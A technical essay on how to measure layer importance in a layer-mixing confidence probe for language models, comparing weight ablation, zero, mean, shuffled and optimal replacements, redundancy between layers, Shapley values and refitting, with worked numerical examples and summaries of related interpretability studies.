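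The choice between removing a layer's weight and replacing its representation changes the confidence values. Suppose a probe has weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and a bias of −1, and an answer has layer scores of 1, 2 and 2. The intact logit is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.8, which gives a confidence of 0.69. Without layer 3, the weighted sum is 1.0 before the bias is added. Weight ablation divides this sum by 0.6, the total of the remaining weights, so the logit is 1.67 − 1 = 0.67 and the confidence is 0.66. Replacing the representation with a zero dummy leaves the sum at 1.0, so the logit is 0 and the confidence is 0.50.

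The table adds two more answers with different surviving sums, and a constant dummy whose score is 2.5.

| Surviving sum R | Weight ablation | Zero dummy | Constant dummy, score 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The order is the same in every column. If two thirds of the answers in the middle row were correct, weight ablation would look almost harmless for that group, while the zero dummy would produce a calibration gap of about 0.17. Both methods remove the same layer and leave the same information, so the gap comes entirely from the dummy.

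A Δ for ECE or the Brier score therefore mixes the loss of the layer's information with the shift or rescaling that the procedure introduces. An experimenter can remove the second effect by recalibrating each ablated probe on separate data. Isotonic regression, which Kyriakou and colleagues suggest for improving the probe, works well for this. It fits a non-decreasing function from scores to observed frequencies and uses only the order of the scores, so all three ablations would end up with identical confidences. Their other suggestion, temperature scaling, wouldn't be enough, because it divides every logit by one fitted number and so rescales the bias together with the layer scores.

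Computing rankings from the logits avoids a small numerical problem. A computer may round very high confidences to exactly 1, which creates ties that aren't in the logits. Rankings computed from the rounded confidences could then differ between procedures.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The argument holds only if the probe adds the layers' contributions into a single number before applying any nonlinear function. The final sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, but a hidden layer inside the probe may not. Suppose the probe outputs the absolute value of the pooled score, which a small network can compute, and two answers have sums of −1 and 0.5 over the remaining layers. With a zero dummy, the outputs are 1 and 0.5, so the first answer ranks higher. With a constant dummy that adds 1 to both sums, the outputs are 0 and 1.5, and the order reverses. The choice of constant can therefore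 affect a nonlinear probe's discrimination as well as its calibration.

Weights that vary between inputs, as in Diatlova and colleagues' speech method, also break the equivalence, even if everything else is linear. Suppose one answer has 0.4 of its weight on the removed layer and a surviving sum of 1.0, while another has 0.1 of its weight on that layer and a surviving sum of 1.1. A zero dummy leaves these sums unchanged and ranks the second answer higher. Weight ablation raises them to 1.67 and 1.22, so it ranks the first answer higher.

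Metrics with a fixed threshold aren't covered either. If the probe accepts only answers with confidence above 0.5, it accepts the answer in the middle row of the table after weight ablation but not with a zero dummy.

### A French average in a Japanese test

Replacing a layer's representation with its mean is neutral only for the data used to compute that mean. The hidden states are standardised on French data, so a zero represents the average French example even when every question is in Japanese.

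Suppose the removed layers have a total weight of 0.3, and their scores average 0 in French and 1.5 in Japanese. They then add 0.45 to the average Japanese logit. A zero dummy removes this, so an answer with a logit of −0.55 drops to −1, and its confidence falls from 0.37 to 0.27. Llama gets most of the Japanese MKQA questions wrong, so lower confidence would probably improve calibration there. The layers would then look harmful when measured by ECE, even if they help the probe distinguish correct Japanese answers from incorrect ones.

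Shuffling within the Japanese test set gives a different result, because a permutation preserves the layers' Japanese average and so leaves the mean logit unchanged. Using a dummy equal to the Japanese mean also leaves the mean logit unchanged. Weight ablation gives another result, because it replaces the removed layer with the average of the remaining layers, which may have a Japanese offset of their own.

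I don't think either treatment of the offset is wrong. With the French mean, Δ includes the layers' whole effect on Japanese confidence, including the offset, while with the Japanese mean it covers only what they contribute to differences between Japanese answers. But the two values of Δ can have opposite signs for ECE, so anyone reporting a calibration result needs to describe the dummy.

None of this affects AUROC or AUPR within one language, but it could if someone pooled answers from several languages into one ranking. A single constant would still preserve the order of R, but a separate mean for each language would shift all of one language's answers up or down relative to another's.

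### Shuffling adds noise

The shuffled logit equals the logit with a zero dummy plus a random term, the weighted sum of the borrowed scores. This term is unrelated to the example, but it can move an incorrect answer above a correct one. For ranking, representation ablation is therefore equivalent to weight ablation with added noise.

Removing a layer from a three-layer probe shows how large the effect can be. The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from *Shared Doubt*. The weights are again 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and half of the answers are correct. Within each group of answers, correct and incorrect, each layer's scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The mean score is higher for correct answers, by 0.5 in layer 1 and by 1 in layers 2 and 3. Within each group, the scores of layers 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9, and the other two pairs of layers have a correlation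 of 0.5.

The weighted sum is then normally distributed too. Let δ be the gap between its averages for correct and incorrect answers, and τ² its variance within either group. The difference between a random correct answer and a random incorrect one has a mean of δ and a variance of 2τ², so

AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2τ²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. For the intact probe:

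δ = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9

τ² = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.288 = 0.808

The first three terms of τ² are the squared weights and the last three come from the correlations. The AUROC is Φ(0.708), or 0.761.

Without layer 3, δ is 0.5, τ² is 0.28, and the AUROC is 0.748. Dividing by 1 − A would multiply δ and τ by the same number, so the AUROC would stay the same, consistent with the equivalence result.

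If the experimenter shuffles layer 3 instead, δ is still 0.5, because the borrowed scores have the same distribution for correct and incorrect answers. But they add variance. A borrowed score may come from either group, so its variance is the 1 within each group plus 0.25 for the gap between the groups. Multiplied by the squared weight of 0.16, this adds 0.2 to τ² and brings it to 0.48. The AUROC falls to 0.695. (The borrowed scores are a mixture of two normal distributions and not exactly normal, but the exact calculation gives the same three digits.)

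| Change to the probe | AUROC | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.761 | |
| Remove layer 3 | 0.748 | 0.013 |
| Shuffle layer 3 | 0.695 | 0.066 |
| Remove layer 1 | 0.766 | −0.005 |
| Shuffle layer 1 | 0.758 | 0.002 |

The Δ values come from the unrounded AUROCs. For layer 3, shuffling gives a Δ about five times as large as removal does, and about four fifths of the shuffling Δ comes from the noise. Layer 2 has the same weight, gap and correlations as layer 3, so its results are identical.

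Removing layer 1 improves the ranking, but shuffling it makes the ranking slightly worse, so someone who only shuffled would conclude that layer 1 helps. Layer 1 would reach an AUROC of 0.638 on its own, but the other two layers already contain its information in a stronger form, and the irrelevant variation it adds at a weight of 0.2 outweighs its benefit. The best possible linear combination would give layer 1 a slightly negative coefficient, about −0.04 against 0.54 for each of the others, which a softmax can't produce.

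If a layer's scores were pure noise, unrelated to correctness and to the other layers, removing the layer would improve the AUROC. Shuffling its scores would change nothing on average, because it would replace one random ordering with another. Shuffling therefore tends to miss layers that lower the AUROC by adding noise. When shuffling does improve the AUROC, the harm the layer was doing must have outweighed the noise that the shuffle added.

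The three-layer example probably exaggerates the problem. With 36 equal weights, each borrowed score is multiplied by 1/36, and its variance by 1/1,296. Suppose all 36 layers are equally informative, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and the intact AUROC is 0.760. Removing three layers then lowers the AUROC by about 0.0003, and shuffling them independently lowers it by about 0.0009. Both drops are negligible in practice, but the shuffling Δ is still about three times the removal Δ, so plotting them on the same axis would wrongly imply that they measure the same quantity.

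Using a separate permutation for each layer reduces the noise. Suppose a window has three layers with equal weights, equal variances and correlations of 0.9. If all three took their scores from the same other example, the errors would tend to have the same sign, and the noise variance would be 2.8 times as large as with independent permutations. Independent permutations do create combinations of neighbouring hidden states that no real example has. This would matter for a nonlinear probe, but a linear one only uses the weighted sum.

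Averaging each example's logit over many shuffles, and then computing one AUROC, removes the noise effect because the random term averages out to a constant. The result is the same as for a mean dummy. Computing an AUROC for each shuffle and averaging those gives only a more precise estimate of an AUROC that still includes the noise.

### Noise and calibration

Calibration behaves differently. In the three-layer example, we can centre each layer's scores so that zero lies midway between the two groups, and set the bias to zero. The logit is the probe's estimate of the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an answer is correct to the probability that it is incorrect. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the true log-odds of an answer with logit z are (δ/τ²) × z. The probe's confidences are right if δ/τ² is 1 and too close to 0.5 if it is above 1.

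For the intact probe, the factor is 0.9 / 0.808, or 1.11. After removing layer 3 and rescaling the weights, it is 1.07. With a zero dummy it is 1.79, a serious error, since an answer given a confidence of 0.73 has a true probability of about 0.86. With shuffling it is about 1.04. In this example, shuffling damages the ranking most but leaves the confidences closest to the truth, because the intact probe was slightly too cautious and the noise weakened the evidence by about enough to correct that.

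The order could change with other numbers. If the intact probe had been perfectly calibrated, shuffling layer 3 would have left it somewhat overconfident. I would therefore be careful with any claim based on only one kind of ablation that a layer matters for calibration, especially if the removed layers hold a large share of the weight.

### Zero, mean or the best constant

Researchers disagreed about replacement values well before anyone ablated confidence probes. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied how much image classifiers depend on individual units by fixing a unit's activation at a constant and measuring the drop in accuracy. Since a very unlikely constant could do drastic damage by itself, they compared setting feature maps to zero with setting them to their average over the training set, removing more and more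 maps from convolutional networks trained to classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Zeros did significantly less damage, and Morcos and colleagues used them in all their other experiments.

This is a little surprising, because the average seems closer to what the network normally receives. One likely reason is that these networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Zero is then an ordinary value that means the feature is absent, whereas the average may be one that few images produce. Morcos and colleagues don't test this explanation.

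Li and Janson found the opposite pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model, where mean ablation did much less damage than zero ablation. They used sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time and measured how far the model's predictions moved from its original ones. For the median component, zero ablation produced about nine times the loss of replacing the component's output with the best possible constant. Mean ablation produced about three times as much loss as that constant, and using a random example's value produced between five and six times as much. The higher loss from a random example's value than from the mean is consistent with the random value adding noise.

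The best possible constant is the method they propose, under the name optimal ablation. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt a model. Deletion means that the model loses information about the input. Spoofing means that the replacement inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one, or receives a combination it never met in training. They want to measure deletion, so they look for the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss:

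a* = the constant a that minimises the expected loss when the component always outputs a

They prove that no other total ablation can have a lower expected loss than replacing the representation with the constant a*. If the replacement is random and independent of the input, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses from fixing each possible value in turn. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, and no fixed value gives a lower expected loss than a*. Since a* also removes all the information about the input, any extra loss from another total ablation must be spoofing.

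Optimal ablation is simple for the layer-mixing probe. Li and Janson usually need gradient descent to find the best constant, a*, because a component's output may have thousands of coordinates. Here the constant hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, but it affects the logit only through its weighted score, a single number added to every example's logit. Finding the best constant is therefore equivalent to removing the layer and refitting b. Every constant gives the same ranking of examples, so optimal ablation gives the same Δ for AUROC and AUPR as zeros, the mean or plain weight ablation. The choice between zero and mean affects only the calibration results.

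Shuffling does differ from the best constant, and they call the difference spoofing. In the three-layer example, shuffling layer 3 worsens performance by 0.066, and spoofing accounts for 0.053 of that. A more general result holds for log loss, which the probe's training minimises apart from the weighting of correct answers and the penalty. Log loss is a convex function of the logit, so random variation around a mean gives an average loss at least as high as the loss at the mean. A random borrowed score therefore can't have a lower expected log loss than a dummy set to the mean of those scores.

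Weight ablation can do better than the best constant, though. In the three-layer example, the best constant for layer 3 is zero, by symmetry, and using it leaves the probe underconfident by a factor of 1.79. Rescaling the weights corrects most of this, which lowers the log loss against the true labels. The proof still holds because it covers only replacements that are independent of the input, whereas weight ablation implicitly replaces the layer's representation with an average of the same example's other layers.

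Statisticians have tried to avoid unrealistic combinations by drawing a missing variable from its distribution given all the others. Li and Janson point out that this makes little sense inside a network, where one neuron's value can often be recovered almost exactly from other neurons in the same layer. Hidden states in neighbouring layers pose a similar problem. A replacement for layer 20 drawn to fit layers 19 and 21 would restore most of the missing information, so layer 20's Δ would be close to zero.

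### How much the choice has mattered

In larger models, the choice of replacement can change the conclusion about which layers matter. Li and Janson repeated an experiment on where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, retrieves facts. The experiment involves hiding the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restoring the original output of a few layers and measuring how much of the lost probability of the correct answer returns. Earlier work hid the subject by adding random noise to it, but Li and Janson used an optimised constant. When they restored the outputs of five adjacent attention layers at the last word, recovery was fairly flat across layers with noise but had a clear peak with the constant. The largest recovery rose from 20.2% with noise to 42.6% with the constant, while the average for groups of five centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

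They also looked at circuits, small sets of connections that are supposed to be enough for a task. Evaluating a circuit means ablating everything outside it, so any spoofing accumulates over many components. On the task with the two names, the best circuits with 1,000 connections had 62% lower loss under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than when ablation used values from random examples. Under the older methods, optimised circuits had 84 to 85% lower loss on that task than circuits other researchers had identified by hand, despite having fewer connections. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-identified one had only 29% lower loss.

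Lower loss doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Li and Janson acknowledge that a tuned constant may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task, although they think a model is unlikely to have many such unused mechanisms. They also concede that some components have no neutral value, because every possible output conveys something definite about the input. The first problem is small for the layer-mixing probe, where tuning the constant can only shift the bias, but it would be more serious for a probe with hidden layers.

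Another way to make zeros neutral is to remove random parts during training, so that the model learns to treat a zero as a missing value. One could train a layer-mixing probe this way by dropping a few random layers for each batch. Li and Janson object that such training produces a different model and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components. The probe would have encountered missing layers before the ablation, but it would also have learned not to depend on any particular layer, which would reduce the Δ values that the experimenter wanted to measure.

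## Redundant layers and misleading drops

A layer's Δ can be near zero because its hidden state holds little information about correctness, or because other layers hold the same information. Leave-one-out can't distinguish these cases, since it always leaves every other layer in place. Adjacent hidden states differ by a single update, so a probe that reads all the layers is likely to receive duplicate information.

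### Two layers that cover for each other

The three-layer example used earlier to compare ablation procedures has two such layers. The probe gives layer 1 a weight of 0.2 and layers 2 and 3 weights of 0.4 each. Within each group of answers, the scores of layers 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9. Removing the weights of every possible combination of layers gives these results:

| Layers the probe still reads | AUROC | Drop |
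|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.761 | |
| 2 and 3 | 0.766 | −0.005 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.748 | 0.013 |
| 2 alone, or 3 alone | 0.760 | 0.000 |
| 1 alone | 0.638 | 0.122 |

Removing either layer 2 or layer 3 alone lowers the probe's performance by 0.013. Removing both lowers it by 0.122, almost five times the sum of the separate drops. Someone who saw only the single removals would conclude that no layer matters much to this probe.

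Even the 0.013 drop in AUROC from removing layer 3 is misleading, because the removal loses little information. Nearly all of the drop occurs because the share of the weight on layer 1, the weakest layer, rises from a fifth to a third. Removing layer 1 as well leaves only layer 2 and brings the AUROC back to 0.760, within 0.0003 of the intact probe's.

A joint drop larger than the sum of the single drops doesn't prove redundancy, because AUROC flattens out as it approaches 1. Suppose a different probe reads two layers with equal weights, each with a gap of 1 and a variance of 1, and with no correlation between them within either group. Its AUROC is 0.841, and removing either layer lowers it by 0.081, to 0.760. Removing both leaves nothing to rank by and lowers it by 0.341, which is more than the 0.162 sum of the single drops even though the layers don't duplicate each other.

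Squared separation, δ²/τ², avoids this problem when the layers are uncorrelated and the weights are the best possible, because each layer then adds its own amount. The two uncorrelated layers have a squared separation of 2 together and 1 each, so the single drops add up to the joint drop. In the three-layer example, removing layer 2 or 3 alone lowers the squared separation by 0.11, but removing both lowers it by 0.75, so the two layers really are redundant.

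With more layers, every Δ can be negligible. In the earlier probe with 36 equally informative layers and an AUROC of 0.760, removing three layers lowers the AUROC by only about 0.0003, removing 18 lowers it by about 0.003, and removing 33 lowers it by about 0.028. A plot of Δ against depth would be flat and close to zero, although each layer reaches an AUROC of 0.694 by itself.

### Signs of redundancy in real models

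Kyriakou and colleagues found evidence of redundancy when they fixed all the layer weights at the same value and trained only the linear part, v. This uniform probe performed about as well as the one with learned weights, though which was better varied between settings. They attribute this partly to adjacent layers being similar, which lets v recover the most useful layers' information from a plain average, and partly to v's many coefficients. They take the result to mean that a probe can recover the confidence signal in several ways, not that all layers carry it equally.

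They then repeated both ablations on the uniform probe. Averaged over datasets, token positions and unseen languages, the effects peaked at the same layers as in the probe with learned weights. The AUROC and AUPR profiles of the two probes had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 in all eight configurations. The effects on calibration were smaller and less concentrated in particular layers. They conclude that the layer structure is a property of the representations, not an artefact of the learned weights.

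That conclusion seems right about the weights, since every window in the uniform probe has the same share of the weight. But redundancy in the hidden states affects both probes. If layers 28 to 34 duplicate one another, removing three of them will have little effect whether the weights are learned or uniform. The agreement between the profiles therefore doesn't show that layers with a small Δ lack the signal.

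Redundancy may also vary with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) takes its main measurements from Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of one of the models in *Shared Doubt*. It compares the size of each layer's update with the size of the residual stream on ten grade-school mathematics problems. The updates' relative size was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Smaller relative updates make neighbouring hidden states more alike. If the 8-billion-parameter models follow the same pattern, a layer in the second half will tend to have a smaller Δ than an equally informative layer in the first half.

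Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time while the model ran. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' computations much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the model's output just as much. So even within the language model, a layer can be important when later layers barely depend on it.

### When removing a layer helps

Layer 1 in the three-layer example reaches an AUROC of 0.638 alone, yet removing it raises the probe's AUROC by 0.005. Even a small positive weight on layer 1 would help only if layer 1 differed more between correct and incorrect answers than the other layers predict. The average of layers 2 and 3 has a variance of 0.95 within each group and a covariance of 0.5 with layer 1, so predicting layer 1 from that average by linear regression gives a slope of 0.5 / 0.95, or 0.526. The average differs by 1 between correct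 and incorrect answers, so the predicted difference in layer 1 is 0.526. The actual difference is slightly smaller, at 0.5, so any positive weight on layer 1 lowers the AUROC.

Δ can also be negative for a layer that would help at the right weight. If layer 1's gap were 0.6, its best weight would be about 0.09, with the other two layers sharing the rest equally. At its actual weight of 0.2, the probe would still do better without it, by about 0.0005. The frozen ablation can't show that a smaller weight would help, because it only compares the current weight with zero.

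The training procedure can also cause a negative Δ. Training starts from equal layer weights, and the softmax can bring a weight close to zero but never exactly to zero. An unhelpful layer may keep too much of its initial weight.

Kyriakou and colleagues suggest another explanation for the improvements they saw after removing later layers. They think the probe probably learns something specific to French from those layers, which doesn't help with other languages. This is plausible, and if it's right, the same layers should help, or at least do no harm, on French questions. A negative Δ in Polish or Japanese isn't enough to establish it, because the three-layer example produces one without any change of language.

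### Removing neighbouring layers together

*Shared Doubt* removes three layers at a time because adjacent layers are redundant. In the three-layer example, removing the window of layers 2 and 3 causes a drop of 0.122, while removing layers 1 and 2 causes a drop of only 0.0003 because layer 3 remains. A window therefore reveals redundancy only if it contains all the layers that can replace one another. A window of three is too small if ten layers carry the same signal.

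Windows also make the location less precise. If only layer 20 matters, the windows covering layers 18–20, 19–21 and 20–22 all produce the same drop, so the plot has a plateau three windows wide. A large drop from one window could come from one layer, two layers that can substitute for each other, or a combination of all three. Removing the same layers one at a time helps distinguish these possibilities.

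The layers at the ends of the stack need separate attention because they appear in fewer windows. A stack of 36 layers has 34 complete windows of three. Layers 3 to 34 appear in three windows each, layers 2 and 35 in two, and layers 1 and 36 in only one. An experimenter could instead centre a window on every layer and cut it short at the ends. The first and last windows would then remove only two layers, and probably less weight, so they might have a smaller Δ for that reason alone.

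The two ends also differ because each block's update stays in the residual stream at later layers. Removing layers 34 to 36 takes out the last three blocks' updates completely, but after removing layers 1 to 3 or a middle window, the later layers still contain the updates from the removed layers. A final window can therefore have a larger Δ than a middle one, which may explain part of any rise or fall near the end of a profile.

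No single window width is right. For a frozen linear probe, an experimenter can store each layer's scores once and try every width, since each removal only needs a new weighted sum. A 36-layer probe has only 666 possible runs of adjacent layers. If the drop in performance stays near zero up to a width of eight and then rises steeply, that's evidence of redundancy that wouldn't show up with a window of three.

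### Removing pairs

Some redundant layers may not be adjacent. To find them, one can remove every pair, which means 630 ablations for 36 layers, and compare each joint drop with the two single drops:

interaction = Δ(both) − Δ(first) − Δ(second)

For layers 2 and 3 in the three-layer example, the interaction is 0.122 − 0.025, or 0.097. A positive value means each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other, although some of the value may come from the flattening of AUROC described above. For layers 1 and 2, the interaction is −0.007, because removing layer 2 lowers AUROC less when layer 1 is already gone.

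A strongly negative interaction indicates that the layers work together. In the earlier four-answer example, where layer 2 cancelled something irrelevant in layer 1's score, the single drops were 0.5 and 0.25. Removing both layers leaves a probe that only guesses, so the joint drop is 0.5. The interaction is −0.25 because removing one layer already eliminates the benefit of combining them.

Removing layers in pairs doesn't solve the problem when many layers share a signal. In the 36-layer example, every pair has a joint drop close to zero. Testing every subset isn't realistic even when each test takes little compute, because 36 layers have about 69 billion subsets.

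Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, describe a more selective approach for features in a regression. They start with the feature of interest, add the remaining features one at a time in order of their correlation with it, and measure the effect of leaving out the group at each step. For the three-layer probe, the successive drops starting from layer 3 would be 0.013, 0.122 and 0.261. The jump at the second step shows that the probe had been using layer 2 to make up for the loss of layer 3. This method needs only as many removals as there are layers, but the last steps remove nearly all of them and so reveal little about the original layer.

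### Shapley values

Leave-one-out measures what a layer adds when all the others are already present. The Shapley value measures what it adds on average over every possible order of adding the layers. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. For layer j of a probe with L layers, it is

φⱼ = Σ over S of [|S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

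The sum runs over every set S of layers that excludes j, and |S| is the number of layers in S. The function v(S) gives the performance of a probe that reads only the layers in S. The factorial factor is the share of all orderings of the layers in which exactly the layers in S come before j.

For the three-layer example, let v be the AUROC minus 0.5, with a value of zero when the probe reads no layers. The six possible orders give these gains:

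| Order of adding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.138 | 0.110 | 0.013 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.138 | 0.013 | 0.110 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −0.012 | 0.260 | 0.013 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −0.005 | 0.260 | 0.006 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −0.012 | 0.013 | 0.260 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −0.005 | 0.006 | 0.260 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.040 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

The Shapley values add up to the probe's whole lead over guessing (0.261, apart from rounding), a property called efficiency. The three leave-one-out differences add up to only 0.020. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) notes that the values from the refitted version of leave-one-out don't generally add up to the total when the variables depend on one another.

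Shapley values give layers 2 and 3 equal credit, whereas leave-one-out gives almost none to either and so makes both seem unimportant. But layer 1 also gets a positive Shapley value of 0.040, about 15% of the total, even though the probe performs better without it. This credit comes entirely from the two orders in which layer 1 is added first. Shapley values are therefore a poor guide to which layers to remove from an existing probe.

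Computing exact Shapley values for 36 layers requires evaluating all 69 billion subsets, so researchers usually estimate them by sampling random orders of the layers. This is manageable for a frozen linear probe, but if every subset needs a newly trained probe, even sampling takes a lot of compute.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated Shapley values for the layers of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They treated each attention or feed-forward part as a player and used accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks as the outcome. They removed parts from the model itself by letting the residual stream pass through unchanged, so their results concern the model's computation rather than a probe's read-out.

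The study limited computation by removing at most four neighbouring sublayers at a time. For the 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B, its formula gives 248 combinations instead of 2⁶⁴. The three sublayers with the highest values accounted for 29% of the total value in that model and about 37% in each of the two larger models. These were mostly very early sublayers, such as the first attention and feed-forward sublayers. Removing one of them could reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, while removing most others made little difference.

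Zhang and colleagues justify the limit of four by noting that a model with many missing parts only guesses, so adding one part back changes almost nothing. They acknowledge that skipping these near-zero terms inflates the values, but say it preserves their order. This argument doesn't apply to a layer-mixing probe, because a single layer can already predict correctness well. In the three-layer example, a limit of one missing layer would leave layer 1 with only one term, −0.005, which would change the sign of that layer's value. With so few removals allowed, the estimate is closer to small windows than to a full Shapley value.

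### Correlated features in regression

Whether Shapley values solve the problem of correlated features is a matter of dispute in statistics. Some researchers argue that they do, because two duplicate features both get credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree. They examine a refitted leave-one-out measure, the increase in mean squared error when one predicts an outcome as well as possible without a given feature. For a linear model, they show that

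importance of feature j = βⱼ² × (the variance of feature j that the other features can't predict)

Here βⱼ is the feature's coefficient in the full model. If two features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, each leaves at most 0.19 of the other's variance unpredicted. At a correlation of 0.99, this falls to 0.02. The measured importance therefore approaches zero as the features become duplicates, however large βⱼ is, an effect they call correlation distortion.

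Suppose an outcome depends only on the first of d features, with coefficient β, and the other features are exact copies of it. Leave-one-out gives the first feature an importance of zero. The Shapley value shares the credit among the copies and gives it β²/d. With 36 copies, that is less than 3% of the value it would have if the features were independent, so both methods make the feature look unimportant. If the outcome instead depends on every feature except the first, and all are again copies, the Shapley value of the first feature is positive even though its coefficient is zero, an error that leave-one-out avoids.

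They also question whether the rules behind Shapley values make sense for prediction. Efficiency requires the values to add up, but importance may not be additive when features interact. Most subsets of features produce poor models, and it isn't clear why the performance of those models should count. A leave-one-out value is the increase in error from dropping a feature, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 has no comparably direct interpretation. They recommend a modified leave-one-out value that divides by the feature's unpredictable variance to recover βⱼ² in a linear model.

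If the outcome is a layer-mixing probe's own logit and the features are its layer scores, βⱼ is the learned layer weight αⱼ, and the corrected importance is αⱼ². The correction removes the effect of redundancy by ignoring how much the other layers can supply, but an experimenter needs to know that to decide whether a layer is dispensable. When two scores are perfectly correlated, the corrected measure becomes zero divided by zero, and Verdinelli and Wasserman think it reasonable to say that the data can't determine the feature's importance.

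Another option is to calculate what leave-one-out would give if the feature were independent of all the others. This removes the distortion caused by correlation, but it requires predictions for combinations of features that rarely or never occur. In one simulation, where one feature was nearly a fixed function of another, the estimate was far too small.

### Refitting after a removal

Refitting usually makes a redundant layer look even less important, because it tests whether the remaining layers can do the job. Suppose we remove layer 3 from the three-layer example and choose new weights for the other two. The best choice gives layer 1 no weight, and the AUROC returns to 0.760. The drop from the original probe shrinks from 0.013 to 0.0003.

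This correctly answers whether the probe needs layer 3, but it doesn't mean layer 3 is uninformative. Refitting after removing layers 2 and 3 together gives an AUROC of only 0.638, since no choice of weight can improve a ranking by layer 1 alone. The comparison is therefore most useful for groups of layers. If performance recovers after refitting, the remaining layers contain enough information to replace the group. Otherwise, if training worked properly, the group contained something this kind of probe can't get from the remaining layers.

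Refitting takes a modest amount of compute here because the hidden states are already stored and the probe is small. With 34 windows and ten random seeds, each configuration needs 340 training runs. The new probe can also learn a different v, which makes recovery easier. The simple example leaves this out.

### Deleting directions within a layer

Redundancy can also exist inside a single hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studies a common experiment in which a researcher finds the direction that a linear probe uses, deletes it from the model's activations, and measures how much worse the model performs. Many researchers take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needed the information and a drop near zero as evidence that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information.

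The main experiments used small four-layer models of five architectures, including a transformer, trained on three tasks: tracking whether a binary string contains an odd or even number of ones (Parity), combining permutations of three objects (S₃), and tracking the nesting depth of brackets (Dyck). Four random seeds for each combination of architecture and task gave 60 trained models. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations of the same layer.

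In 58 of the 60 models, the probe refitted after the deletion was within 0.02 of its starting accuracy. For the transformer on Dyck, accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For one of the state-space models on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Jiang illustrates the reason with a hidden state that stores the same value twice, as (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second. Whether the model also fails depends on which copy it uses.

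To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang used an older method called iterative nullspace projection. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on one layer's activations.
2. Delete the direction it uses.
3. Train another probe on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Continue until no linear probe beats chance, or until the number of deleted directions reaches a fixed limit.

The experimenter then deletes all these directions while the model runs. Removing many arbitrary directions can itself damage a model, so Jiang compared the result with deleting random subspaces of equal size. Jiang measured the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the deletion removed.

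On Parity and S₃, deleting a single direction had caused drops of at most 4.9% by this measure in the small models, although an appendix lists drops of 19% and 32% for two Parity models, with no explanation of the difference. Iterated deletion caused drops of 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces caused drops of less than 4%. So the information that had looked unimportant was in a part of the activations that the models depended on.

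Two pretrained models, fine-tuned on Parity, gave similar results. Pythia-160M, a transformer, lost 0.71 of its accuracy above chance, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model, lost 0.89. Deleting random subspaces reduced it by only 0.024 for Pythia and 0.013 for Mamba. These averages are uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over four seeds for Pythia, and the deletion was often incomplete. New probes still reached an average accuracy of 0.54 in Pythia and 0.64 in Mamba, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On Dyck, the comparison is much less clear because deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced Pythia's accuracy above chance by 0.42.

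Jiang also compared the layer where a probe read the information best with the layer where deleting its direction did most damage. On Dyck these differed in all three pretrained models tested:

| Model | Most readable layer | Layer with the largest drop | Size of that drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 19 | 46% |

In Mamba-130M, deleting the direction at the most readable layer caused a drop of less than 1%. The paper's summary presents this mismatch between readability and the effect of deletion as general, but it doesn't hold for every task. On Parity and S₃, both measures peaked at layer 11 in Pythia-160M (counting from 0), and no layer in Mamba-130M produced a clearly larger drop than deleting a random direction did. The comparison also deletes only single directions, so it measures how sensitive a layer is to a small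 change, not where the model needs the information.

### From directions to whole layers

With layers, too, the probe must be refitted before drawing a conclusion, whether the frozen drop is large or close to zero. The matched control would also be useful here: for a window of three layers, one could remove many random sets of three with about the same total weight. If removing layers 14 to 16 causes a much larger drop than removing these sets, the amount of weight removed doesn't fully explain the effect. But removing scattered layers usually leaves their close neighbours in place, so the random sets give a lower baseline than other runs of adjacent layers would. Comparing with both would show how much of the effect comes from adjacency.

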